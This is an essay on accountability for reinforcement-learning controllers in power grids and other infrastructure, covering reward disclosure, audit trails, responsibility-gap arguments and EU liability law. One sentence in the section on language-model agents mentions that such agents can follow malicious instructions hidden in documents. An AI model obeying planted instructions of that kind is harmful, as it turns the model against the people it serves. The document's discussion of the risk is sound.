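# Accountability for reinforcement learning controllers in critical national infrastructure

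## How learning controllers work and what accountability requires

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward over time. A learning controller is software trained by RL that takes or recommends actions in a physical or financial system, such as adjusting the voltage at a power station or the cooling in a data centre. A few such controllers now work in power grids, industrial plants and stock exchanges, and engineers are testing many more.

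These settings belong to critical national infrastructure, meaning the facilities, networks and systems whose loss would seriously disrupt essential services, public safety or the economy. Governments draw up their own lists, most of which include energy, water, transport, communications and finance. The companies that run this infrastructure already answer to regulators and courts for what their equipment does. With a learning controller, though, a training algorithm produces the operating rule, based on a reward that engineers write. The concern is that the means of holding people to account for such controllers have not kept up, because of three failures: undisclosed reward design, inadequate audit trails and unclear responsibility.

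### A voltage controller as an example

Electrical equipment tolerates only a narrow range of voltage. Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value ("per unit"), so 1.00 is exactly on target, and a common normal band runs from 0.95 to 1.05. Suppose a regional grid company installs a learning controller to keep voltages in that band. Every five minutes, the control centre's software takes a snapshot of the grid. The controller's observation consists of the voltages at the grid's connection points, called buses, and the power flowing on its lines, all taken from this snapshot. The controller's action might be to give several power stations new voltage set points, change a transformer setting or switch a capacitor. The policy is the learned rule that maps observation to action, and in modern systems it is a neural network.

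During training, a formula scores each action with a number called the reward. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Several of the researchers work at ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states. Their controller receives a positive reward if the voltage at every bus is between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit. It receives a fixed penalty if any bus is outside that band but all are between 0.8 and 1.2, and a heavy penalty in any worse case. Designers can add terms for the energy lost in the lines or the number of devices moved. Even the simple formula reflects a judgement about whose voltage matters. The penalty is the same whether one bus or fifty are slightly out of band, so without a further term the controller gains no reward for bringing some buses back into the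 band if it cannot bring back all of them.

Training maximises the expected discounted return, which adds up rewards over time. By the definition of van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of RL for grids, the value of a policy π from a starting state s is, written out term by term,

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\,\big]$$

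Here r_0 is the reward for the policy's first action, r_1 the reward for its second, and so on up to the last step, T. 𝔼 is the average over chance events, such as a cloud passing over a solar farm. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. If one step lasts five minutes and γ is 0.99, a reward one hour ahead counts for 89 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward a day ahead for less than 6 per cent. Wear that shortens a transformer's life by years therefore has almost no effect on the total unless the designers include the wear itself in the reward.

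A step can also be one attempt to correct a fixed snapshot of the grid, rather than five minutes of real time. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020) describes a prototype that Diao, Shi and colleagues built for the Chinese province of Jiangsu. The paper lists a discount factor of 0.99 but treats each snapshot as a separate episode. The controller makes repeated attempts to correct the same snapshot, so the discounting favours a quick fix within it and gives no weight to the next hour. Anyone who wants to know what such a controller optimises therefore has to ask for the discount factor and the definition of a step as well as the reward.

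### From the reward to the control room

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes the life cycle of a voltage controller trained with the soft actor–critic algorithm for a provincial grid in East China. Power engineers or system operators first choose the objective, which may be to maintain voltages, reduce losses or both, and set the threshold for every limit. The developers turn these choices into a reward and collect historical snapshots of the grid, taken at five-minute intervals.

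Training then runs as a loop. The software loads a snapshot into a grid simulator, the policy proposes an action, the simulator computes the resulting voltages and flows, and the reward formula scores them. The loop repeats until the action meets the goal, the simulation breaks down or the attempts run out. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make actions with higher long-run scores more likely, and moves on to the next snapshot. Early in training, the policy's actions are close to random. Chen, Qu and colleagues (2022) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems* that grid companies generally keep poorly trained policies off real grids for this reason. Developers without a good simulator can instead train on logs from the existing controllers. This removes the danger of trying poor actions on a real grid during training, but the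 policy learns little about situations missing from the logs.

Developers hold back some snapshots for testing. In one of the East China case studies, they collected about 9,000, trained the policy on about 6,000 and tested it on the rest. The trained policy cleared every voltage violation within two attempts. In service, a power-flow calculation on the current state of the grid verifies each proposed action before anyone implements it. A check that blocks or replaces an action that would break a fixed limit is called a runtime shield. The control-room operator, who supervises the system during a shift, can usually override the controller as well.

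Once the controller is in service, the company can freeze the policy or retrain it. A frozen policy stays as the engineers tested it while the grid changes, with new solar farms, new lines and new patterns of demand. Retraining adapts the policy to those changes but replaces the version that the engineers tested. The East China team recommends updating every day. Diao and colleagues ran several training processes side by side, updated them twice a week and picked the best performer for use. Even at the slower rate, a control room could use up to a hundred different policies in a year under one product name, and an investigator would have to find out which one was running at the minute under investigation.

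### Fixed feedback loops and optimisation solvers

Grids regulated voltage automatically long before RL. In a feedback loop, as *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) lays out its parts, a comparator computes the error between the system's present state and a goal, and a controller acts to reduce it. A common version for voltage is the droop rule. An inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid, injects or absorbs reactive power (the component of alternating current that supports voltage without doing net work) in proportion to the error:

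$$q = -k\,(V - V_{ref})$$

The settings of a droop rule include its objective, the target V_ref, and the slope k, which determines how strongly the device responds to deviations from that target. An inspector can read both, but the values alone don't show why the engineer chose them. In tests for *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (2025), optimised slopes performed better than uniform ones when voltages strayed far from target, but worse in calmer hours because they over-corrected near the inverters. Still, a droop rule has few such choices to explain, and its settings stay the same unless an engineer changes them.

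Each time it runs, an optimisation solver computes new settings from an explicit statement of the problem: a quantity to minimise, the limits to respect and a model of the grid. Diao and colleagues wrote their task both as an optimisation problem and as a reward. The optimisation problem is to minimise line losses subject to limits on voltages, line flows and generators. In the reward, the voltage and line limits become penalties, with constants that the designers set by hand, so a violation lowers the reward but is not ruled out. However, a solver's objective can also include penalties. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) poses voltage control as an optimisation problem with one cost coefficient for power loss and another for voltage violation.

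A solver and a trained policy differ more sharply in where the objective is written down once the system is running. A solver needs its objective every time it runs, so the objective is part of the software in service. A trained policy contains no written objective. In the configuration that Diao and colleagues report, it is a network with two to five hidden layers of 64 units, some tens of thousands of numbers in all. Its objective, the reward, stays in the training code, perhaps on a supplier's computer. Deleting that code would not change how a frozen controller behaves. An outsider could try to infer the reward from the controller's behaviour, a technique known as inverse RL, but different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

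Engineers still have good reasons to want learned policies. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that solvers perform poorly at rearranging the connections inside substations, because the options multiply and the physics is nonlinear. Many methods therefore consider only a few substations, approximate the physics or consider only a single moment. A trained policy can act without searching, and Diao and colleagues report actions in under 20 milliseconds. The simulated gains can be large. On a distribution network in *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for power-system RL, the best learned policy cut losses by 34 per cent compared with no control, while a droop rule cut them by less than 1 per cent. The learned policies also curtailed or shifted roughly ten times as much energy as the droop rule. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what curtailment costs and who bears it, which the loss figures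 do not measure. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that researchers designed with several European grid operators, reports that existing RL methods still struggle with the hard physical constraints of real systems.

In practice the three kinds of control overlap. Conventional automatic voltage control already has three layers: local regulators that respond in seconds, zone controllers that respond in minutes, and an optimiser that resets the zones' targets over a quarter of an hour to several hours. The East China team added its learned actions on top of that system. After a fault, an investigator would have to separate the effects of the three layers and the learned actions on the same voltage.

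### Agents built on language models

RL researchers call the thing that learns an "agent". The word now also means a language model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools, and much of the official guidance of 2025 and 2026 on "agentic AI" is about this second kind. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), focuses on agents built on language models and notes that other types exist, including some that use fixed rules or other neural networks. In May 2026 a group of national cyber security agencies issued joint guidance, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and NCSC New Zealand each published as *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The guidance names critical infrastructure among its intended readers, but the summary accompanying the New Zealand version states that it primarily concerns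 systems based on large language models. It is therefore not a rulebook for a grid company's RL voltage controller.

A language-model agent receives its goal as written instructions and acts through tools such as databases and browsers. It can go wrong by calling a tool that does not exist, or by following a malicious instruction hidden in a document. A voltage controller reads no instructions, and its possible actions are a short list of set points and switches. IMDA's list of an agent's components runs from the model and its instructions through memory and planning to tools and protocols. A reward is not on the list, although it is the first thing an outsider would need to know about a learning controller. (Developers use RL to train language models too, but that alone does not make them learning controllers in the present sense.)

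Several of IMDA's recommendations still apply. A company should limit the controller's actions in advance, which for a voltage controller means fixed limits on set points and a closed list of devices. Before deployment, it should assign responsibilities to its staff and suppliers. It should also make actions traceable, introduce the system gradually and monitor it afterwards. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, which is an obvious risk for a control-room operator who has approved ten thousand sound suggestions. It recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, the joint guidance treats accountability as a separate risk, alongside privilege, design and configuration, behaviour and structure. *Who's Accountable When AI Agents Go Rogue?* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research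 school RSIS, adds that oversight should match a system's degree of autonomy. This suits learning controllers, because one that recommends set points to a person needs different safeguards from one that sends them straight to the power station.

### What accountability requires

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people value in officials and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. People often use "accountable" in the first sense, as loose praise. The second, stricter sense matters here because an outsider can check whether such an arrangement exists.

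*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition also fits a private utility that has to answer to an energy regulator, a court or an accident inquiry. The actor is the infrastructure company that runs the controller, whether a utility, plant owner, exchange or trading firm. The controller cannot be the actor because it has no obligations and a fine has no meaning for it.

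The definition excludes some things that are mistaken for accountability. A company that publishes its reward on a website is transparent, but it is not held to account unless a body can question it about the reward and judge its answer. A runtime shield is a form of control, not accountability, because nobody has to explain anything when it blocks an action. Consulting customers beforehand does not qualify either, because an actor accounts for its conduct after the fact, though Bovens points out that the prospect of being questioned shapes conduct in advance. The actor need not actually face consequences, but Bovens argues that unless they are possible, it is merely supplying information.

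Suppose that voltages in one town rise overnight and damage equipment in several hundred homes. The regulator asks the grid company to explain. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a description of the task that begins with establishing facts and assigning causality. To do that, the regulator needs a record of what happened that night. It also needs to know the controller's objective, to tell whether the controller malfunctioned or did what its designers had asked for. Finally, it needs somebody who has a duty to answer. Each of the three failures occurs when one of these is missing.

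**Undisclosed reward design** means that the forum cannot obtain the objective: the reward's terms and weights, the discount factor and the reasons for them. Disclosure to the forum is enough, even if the public never sees the formula. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) argues that the risks of RL come from how designers specify the task at the outset, and that specifying a reward is often a public policy decision. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to the observations and actions, because whoever defines them decides what the system can take into account. If the designers leave the voltages of a rural line out of the observation, no reward will make the policy respond to them directly. Reward misspecification, a mismatch between the reward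 as written and what its designers or the public want, is a separate problem that can affect disclosed and undisclosed rewards alike.

**An inadequate audit trail** is a record from which an outsider cannot reconstruct what the controller did, under which version and why. For the voltage controller, an adequate trail would include every observation, the action proposed, the action carried out, any intervention by the shield or the operator, and the version of the policy, along with the reward, data and simulator used to produce it. Even this record can only partly explain why the controller acted, because reasons cannot be read directly from a neural network's weights. Chapman and colleagues see this as the main difference from more transparent decision methods. But with a complete record, an investigator can rerun the same policy on the same observation and change one input at a time. Access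 to data is another obstacle. The East China paper states that its operational data cannot be made public, so a regulator with legal powers could check the results but an independent researcher could not.

**Unclear responsibility** means that no person or organisation has a settled duty to answer. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. For example, an engineer may have set the voltage limits, one supplier written the reward, another provided the simulator and somebody else approved the latest retraining, while an operator was on shift. Bovens says a forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its most senior official, any member for the conduct of all, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Holding the whole organisation to account is the easiest option for a grid company, because the company is a legal person with assets, but this leaves out the supplier that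 wrote the reward unless a contract or statute brings that supplier in. The company may also face what Bovens calls many eyes, where a safety inspector, a market regulator and a court each apply different criteria to the same incident. Unclear responsibility is a weaker condition than a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. A better contract might resolve unclear responsibility, whereas philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps ever arise.

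Conventional controllers can have all three failures too. Plants lose logs, and engineers retire without recording why they chose a slope. A missing record at a site with a learning controller therefore counts against RL only if comparable sites with conventional controllers keep better records.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical and legal arguments can establish that a failure is possible and what would count as one, but not how often it happens. Reports of deployments are closer to practice, but most of the detailed ones come from the teams that built the systems, who have good reason to describe performance and little reason to say who would be accountable for a fault. A regulator's file on a single controller is rarer but better evidence, because it shows what the company had to disclose when the regulator asked, though it covers only that case.

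Experiments can isolate a cause. Shi and colleagues trained voltage controllers on grid models with line impedances wrong by up to 20 per cent, then tested them on the correct models. The controllers still regulated voltage well but were somewhat less effective at reducing losses. Although the paper's title refers to real-world power systems, and one of its models is the detailed model of New England's grid that ISO New England uses, every test took place in simulation. Such experiments provide considerable evidence about the effects of wrong models but very little about failed sensors or what control room staff do under pressure.

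Legal texts set out duties but don't show whether anyone complies with them. Inspections, surveys and accident investigations provide evidence of compliance, but only at the sites examined. Their statistics can also miss incidents that involved RL, because a company's audit trail may be too poor to connect an incident with its controller. A low number of reported accidents could therefore mean that controllers are safe, that few are in use, or that records are bad. Trials of remedies can show that a better log or a disclosed reward is feasible and what it costs. If a trial includes a real forum, it can also show whether regulators use the remedy.

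## Philosophical and legal arguments about who is responsible

Suppose a utility buys its voltage controller from a vendor and hires an integrator, a firm that combines equipment from different suppliers, to connect it to the control centre. The vendor retrains the controller's policy every weekend on recent grid snapshots. One Sunday it installs a new version that has passed the usual tests. On Wednesday, when a line is out for maintenance and the sun is strong, the new policy raises the voltage set points at two solar plants. The voltage in one town stays at 1.15 per unit, far above the normal band, for twenty minutes until the control-room operator overrides the controller. Several hundred households lose boilers and refrigerators, and a bakery loses its ovens and three days' trade.

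Five parties had a part in this, and each of them knew something different.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The recent snapshots included no hour with that line out | Test the new policy on simulated outages |
| Integrator | The runtime shield checked each set point, but not the voltages that would result | Add a power-flow check |
| Utility | The line would be out on Wednesday | Warn the vendor, or switch to its older controls that day |
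| Control-room operator | A voltage alarm had sounded, but the display did not show that the policy was new | Override the controller sooner |
| Regulator | The utility used a learning controller with weekly updates | Require notice or approval of each update |

### Matthias's argument

The best-known argument that nobody may be responsible in such a case dates from 2004. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines. Whoever runs a machine answers for the consequences as long as it works to the manufacturer's specification, and the manufacturer answers if it does not. The operating manual marks the boundary, because it tells users what to expect and so gives them control. The argument that learning machines upset this arrangement has four premises:

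1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice between alternatives.
2. The makers of a learning machine lack that control, because its rules change while it works and a neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned.
3. The people who run the machine often cannot supervise it, because it has information that they lack or acts too fast for them.
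4. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

Matthias argues that some harms will occur for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. In one of his examples, a lift that uses RL to adapt to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery, so nobody could have predicted that particular wait. A mathematical proof that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum would not have made it predictable, since such a proof allows for errors along the way.

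The second premise fits the lift better than the voltage controller. Matthias assumes that an RL system keeps learning by trial and error in service, so nobody can check what it has learned before it changes again. Grid developers usually train their controllers in simulators instead. The policy did not change between Sunday and Wednesday, and anyone with a copy of it and a model of the grid could have run it with the line out and seen the result. Nobody can tell from a network's weights how it will behave in every case, so testers learn only about the cases they try, but that does not mean the vendor had no control. A controller that kept learning on the live grid would be much closer to the case Matthias had in mind.

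How far the third premise holds depends on how quickly the controller must act. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) see a role for operation without routine human involvement in tasks such as balancing load within milliseconds, where people are too slow to act. A controller that acts every five minutes leaves time for an override, if the operator can tell something is wrong. The fourth premise is less plausible for the utility, which still had its older voltage controls, than for a task such as rearranging the connections inside substations, where conventional solvers struggle.

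In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) object to the first premise. They cite psychological research suggesting that people often do not know the real reasons for their own actions and control them less than they suppose, though they acknowledge that some of these findings have proved hard to reproduce. People still hold one another responsible every day, so limited knowledge and control cannot be enough to create a responsibility gap. They attribute the problem instead to what they call a vulnerability gap. Blame and apology make people more responsible only if they are exposed to the people they harm, and the staff behind an autonomous system rarely are. The vendor's engineers may never hear from anyone in the town. If this is right, requiring those engineers to appear before an inquiry might help, but better predictions would not solve the problem.

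### Many hands

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when a system does not learn. The problem of many hands, which Bovens describes, goes back to a 1980 article on government officials by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and listed three further barriers. People accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software firms claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

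Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) restate the problem for infrastructure, arguing that handing operational decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators, infrastructure owners and the system itself. They offer this as the starting point for a proposal on human oversight, not as a finding from incidents. The Wednesday case shows how such blurring could happen. The vendor knew which conditions were missing from the training data and the utility knew that those conditions were coming, but either fact alone looked harmless.

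Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several responsibility gaps, and that learning is only one of their causes. He described the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame because everyone has a legitimate excuse. On Wednesday, the vendor can plead that it did not know about the outage, and the utility can plead that it did not know about the data.

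A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain to one another what they and their systems are doing. The operator could not explain to a colleague why the set points rose. A public accountability gap opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies, often because discretion has moved to technical staff or private contractors whose work nobody scrutinises. The regulator may have to tell the town that the answer is in the vendor's training code. The last of the four, the active responsibility gap, exists before any accident, when people do not recognise a duty to prevent harm or lack the means or motivation to fulfil it. The vendor's staff might sincerely believe that their job is to raise the average reward and that outages are the utility's responsibility.

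The distinction matters because the gaps need different remedies. A complete audit trail would let the regulator explain Wednesday's event to the town, but it would not by itself make anyone blameworthy for it. It also would not have prompted the vendor to ask about planned maintenance.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also say that a well-designed arrangement should meet a condition they call tracing. For each relevant action of the system, at least one person in the chain of design, development and use should understand what the system can and cannot do, and know that others may justly hold them to account for it. The Wednesday arrangement does not meet this condition. The vendor's engineers understood the policy's limits but did not regard the town's voltage as their concern, while the utility's managers knew they would have to answer for the voltage but did not understand the policy. The utility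 could meet the condition by appointing an engineer with access to the vendor's test results and the authority to refuse an update.

### Blame at the control desk

In practice, people usually find someone to blame for an accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame can fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technological system.

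Elish's first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the feedwater, which made the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a separate tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off pumps that the safety system had started, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

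Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also stated that the event would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made things worse, but she objects that attention moved away from the people who designed the control room, the managers who kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the regulators who neglected valve maintenance.

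Three Mile Island involved no learning controller, and that accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 are too few to establish how often blame is misplaced. But they give an investigator something specific to check. In the Wednesday case, the control-room log shows an alarm at 13:02 and an override at 13:22. An investigator who read only that log would conclude that the operator was slow. The investigator would need the integrator's specification to learn that the display gave no sign of a new policy, and the vendor's files to learn that training data was missing.

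Somebody does take the blame in a crumple zone, so it is not a responsibility gap, but it may conceal one, or conceal somebody else's responsibility. A formal right of approval does not necessarily protect the operator either. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish a supervisor, who can interrupt the system, from a gatekeeper, who must approve its actions before it can take them. If the utility made its operators gatekeepers but did not change the display, they would approve the same set points with no more information than before, and the decision would formally be theirs.

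### The choice to deploy

One reply to Matthias is that whoever chooses to deploy a predictably unpredictable system can be held responsible for that choice, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular accident. Vallor and Vierkant call this the most obvious reply and credit it to the philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts whose manual did not properly warn of their dangers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that the manager of a car company can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that it was insufficiently predictable. They think the same reasoning is more controversial for developers, who have less say in such decisions.

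By this reply, the utility's managers are the first to be held responsible for what happened on Wednesday, because they agreed to weekly retraining without running a test of their own. But the reply cannot mean that deploying anything unpredictable is wrong. If the controller had prevented many more voltage problems than it caused, refusing to use it would also have harmed people. The managers are therefore accountable for whether they took enough care, and somebody has to set that standard.

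Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous systems with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions, and society accepts this as long as the risk is as low as technology allows and no group bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that AI lacks the settled standards of care that exist for bridges. They also object to letting engineers alone set the threshold of acceptable risk. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying exclusively on professional opinion, because it can be biased towards the profession's own interests. A utility that judged its testing only by the vendor's customary practice would be open to the same objection.

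Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) and denies that any gap exists. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, a later paper by John Danaher, summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. If investigators can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, the demand for a culprit is misguided and there is still no gap. Tigard adds that people already deal with agents that cannot answer for themselves, for example by holding owners accountable for dogs that bite, and that they can likewise demand that a machine do better in future.

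The second half of the dilemma is persuasive about blame but leaves other questions open. A household with a ruined boiler may accept that nobody deserves blame and still want to know what happened and who will pay. Accountability in Bovens's sense does not depend on anyone being blameworthy, so a responsibility gap, where one exists, would not excuse an accountability failure. The utility can owe the regulator a full explanation of what happened on Wednesday even if its conduct turns out to have been faultless.

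Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a case in which a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it does. An engineer who sends out an unpredictable vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is clearly responsible if it injures someone. So is an engineer who ignores a known high risk or wants to cause harm. Gaps can therefore arise only when everyone has taken due care, and Königs finds that those who warn of them have not specified when they would occur.

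That rules out a responsibility gap in many versions of the Wednesday story. If the vendor skipped its tests to save time, it is responsible. If the utility received a written warning about outages and filed it unread, it is responsible too. A gap is possible only in a version where the vendor tested simulated outages, the integrator checked voltages, the utility shared its maintenance schedule, and the excursion happened anyway. Königs stipulates that a single engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle, to leave aside the problem of many hands. On Wednesday, each party may have taken reasonable care over its own part while nobody took care of the connections between the parts. Königs thinks some of his findings will carry over to such cases but does not work out how.

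Königs also disputes the fear, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci share, that responsibility gaps would weaken incentives to prevent harm. He argues that careless people remain blameworthy and so still have reason to take care. This reply works only if somebody can find out who was careless, which requires records, and these generally get too little weight in the philosophical papers. If the vendor overwrites each old policy and keeps no test results, the regulator cannot tell whether it tested thoroughly or not at all, and the incentive to take care weakens even though there is no gap in Königs's sense.

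Some authors object to the terms of the debate. Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, argues against Königs that one cannot be indifferent to a responsibility gap, because calling something a gap in responsibility already implies that it is a problem. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. It is useful to separate not knowing what happened from having been unable to prevent it, because better records can show what happened without giving anyone more control.

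This reasoning cannot show how often gaps occur. Königs's test gives the condition for a gap, but to apply it an investigator would need a set of real incidents and evidence of what every party knew and did in each one. The hypothetical cannot replace that evidence, because changing one row of the table is enough to create or remove a gap.

### Who pays after harm

Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but a court can order a company to pay without finding that anyone deserves blame. A utility's licence and the accompanying technical rules typically require the utility to keep supply voltage within limits. Where that duty is non-delegable, the utility can hire a vendor to do the work but remains liable if the vendor fails. It cannot defend itself before the regulator by saying that somebody else retrained the controller. However, a penalty for breaching a licence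 does not automatically compensate the town, and in many US states regulator-approved tariffs shield utilities from claims for ordinary negligence.

To win a negligence claim, a household must show that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of damage. Courts generally require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, and people in the industry know that excessive voltage ruins appliances. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the American legal scholar Ryan Calo's worry that the emergent behaviour of AI will unsettle this test, but the worry therefore seems overstated for a voltage controller. A lack of care is harder to prove, because the vendor, the integrator and the utility hold the evidence.

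Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. In the European Union the main example is product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for damage that its defective product causes. The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

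The revised directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's own machines or in the cloud, with an exception for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Several provisions bear directly on Sunday's retraining:

- A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control, so the vendor could not rely on the fact that the original policy was sound.
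- If the utility had substantially modified the controller itself, outside the vendor's control, the utility would count as the manufacturer of the modified product.
- When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must take into account the effect of any ability to go on learning after the product reached the market.
- A substantial modification through an update or continued learning counts, according to the directive's recitals, as a new entry into the market or into service. A controller installed in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a later retraining, if the change was substantial enough.

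The directive also addresses the imbalance of evidence. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, and if the defendant withholds the relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A poor audit trail may therefore weaken a company's position in court. The directive still makes some allowance for Matthias's concern about foresight. A manufacturer can generally avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone, not just the manufacturer, to discover the defect, although member states may limit this defence.

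Households may be able to sue their distribution company instead of the vendor. Electricity is a product under both directives, and in *Cafpi v Enedis* (2022) the EU's Court of Justice held that a distribution company that changes the voltage of electricity for delivery to final customers is its producer. If national courts follow that ruling under the new directive, a household served by such a company could argue that electricity at 1.15 per unit was defective, without having to mention the policy, the reward or the retraining.

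That would be good for the household, but much of what happened on Wednesday would remain unexplained. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against what they call legal solutionism, the belief that new liability rules are enough to close responsibility gaps. People can know who pays and still not know how to prevent the next accident, and a rich company may treat compensation as a cost of doing business. The utility's insurer could settle every household's claim without anyone asking why the snapshots contained no outages.

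The bakery is in a weaker position than the households. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the bakery cannot claim at all if it is a company. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, so even a sole trader could not recover the price of ovens used only for the business. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner uses the data privately too. It does not cover lost trade on its own or damage to the defective product itself. The bakery must therefore rely on its supply contract or on national negligence law.

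A second EU measure, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the bakery. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The bakery therefore has to prove carelessness under its own country's rules of evidence, and its chances may depend on whether the vendor still has a copy of the policy that was running on Sunday.

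## Controllers in service in grids, plants and data centres

An accident like the one on Wednesday can happen only where a learning controller acts on real equipment without a person approving each action. At least three companies have given controllers that authority: a chemical producer in Japan, a power utility in Dubai, and Google in its data centres. Grid operators have been more cautious. State Grid, China's largest grid company, installed a controller in Jiangsu in 2019, but it appears mainly to have given advice.

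### The Jiangsu prototype

State Grid's Jiangsu company put the prototype into its control centre in November 2019. Every five minutes a policy trained with the soft actor–critic algorithm receives a snapshot of the grid and proposes voltage set points for 12 generators at five power plants. The plants serve the city of Zhangjiagang, where the high-voltage grid has 45 substations and about 100 lines. The aims are to cut transmission losses by at least 0.5 per cent, hold every bus voltage between 0.97 and 1.07 per unit and keep every line within its rating.

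Diao and colleagues, whose work the Jiangsu company funded, report on six weeks from 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020. They collected 7,249 snapshots. A snapshot every five minutes would have given about 12,000, and they do not explain the difference. The controller found valid actions for 99.41 per cent of the snapshots, all but about 43. Of the 1,019 snapshots with a voltage violation, it cleared 1,014 completely and improved the other five. Losses fell by 3.6 per cent on average.

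The 3.6 per cent saving comes from power-flow calculations of what each action would do to the snapshot, not from metering. One sentence in the paper describes the controller adjusting the generators every five minutes, but the closing pages mention a separate pilot, then still under way, to apply learned controls directly by switching capacitors and reactors in a small zone. *Grid Mind*, a presentation from the same research institute (Shi and Wang, 2019), describes the intended arrangement, in which the software suggests an action and its expected effect, and a supervisor verifies it before anything changes on the grid. Shi and Wang expected the software to assist operators in the medium term and to become the core of an automated system in the long term. The 2019 prototype was therefore probably advisory, and the paper does not report how often staff followed its advice.

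The developers did publish the reward, so an outsider can test it by hand:

$$r = \begin{cases} -F/10 - U/100 & \text{if any limit is broken} \\ 50 - 1000\,\Delta & \text{if no limit is broken and } \Delta < 0 \\ -100 & \text{if no limit is broken and } \Delta \ge 0.02 \\ -1 - 50\,\Delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

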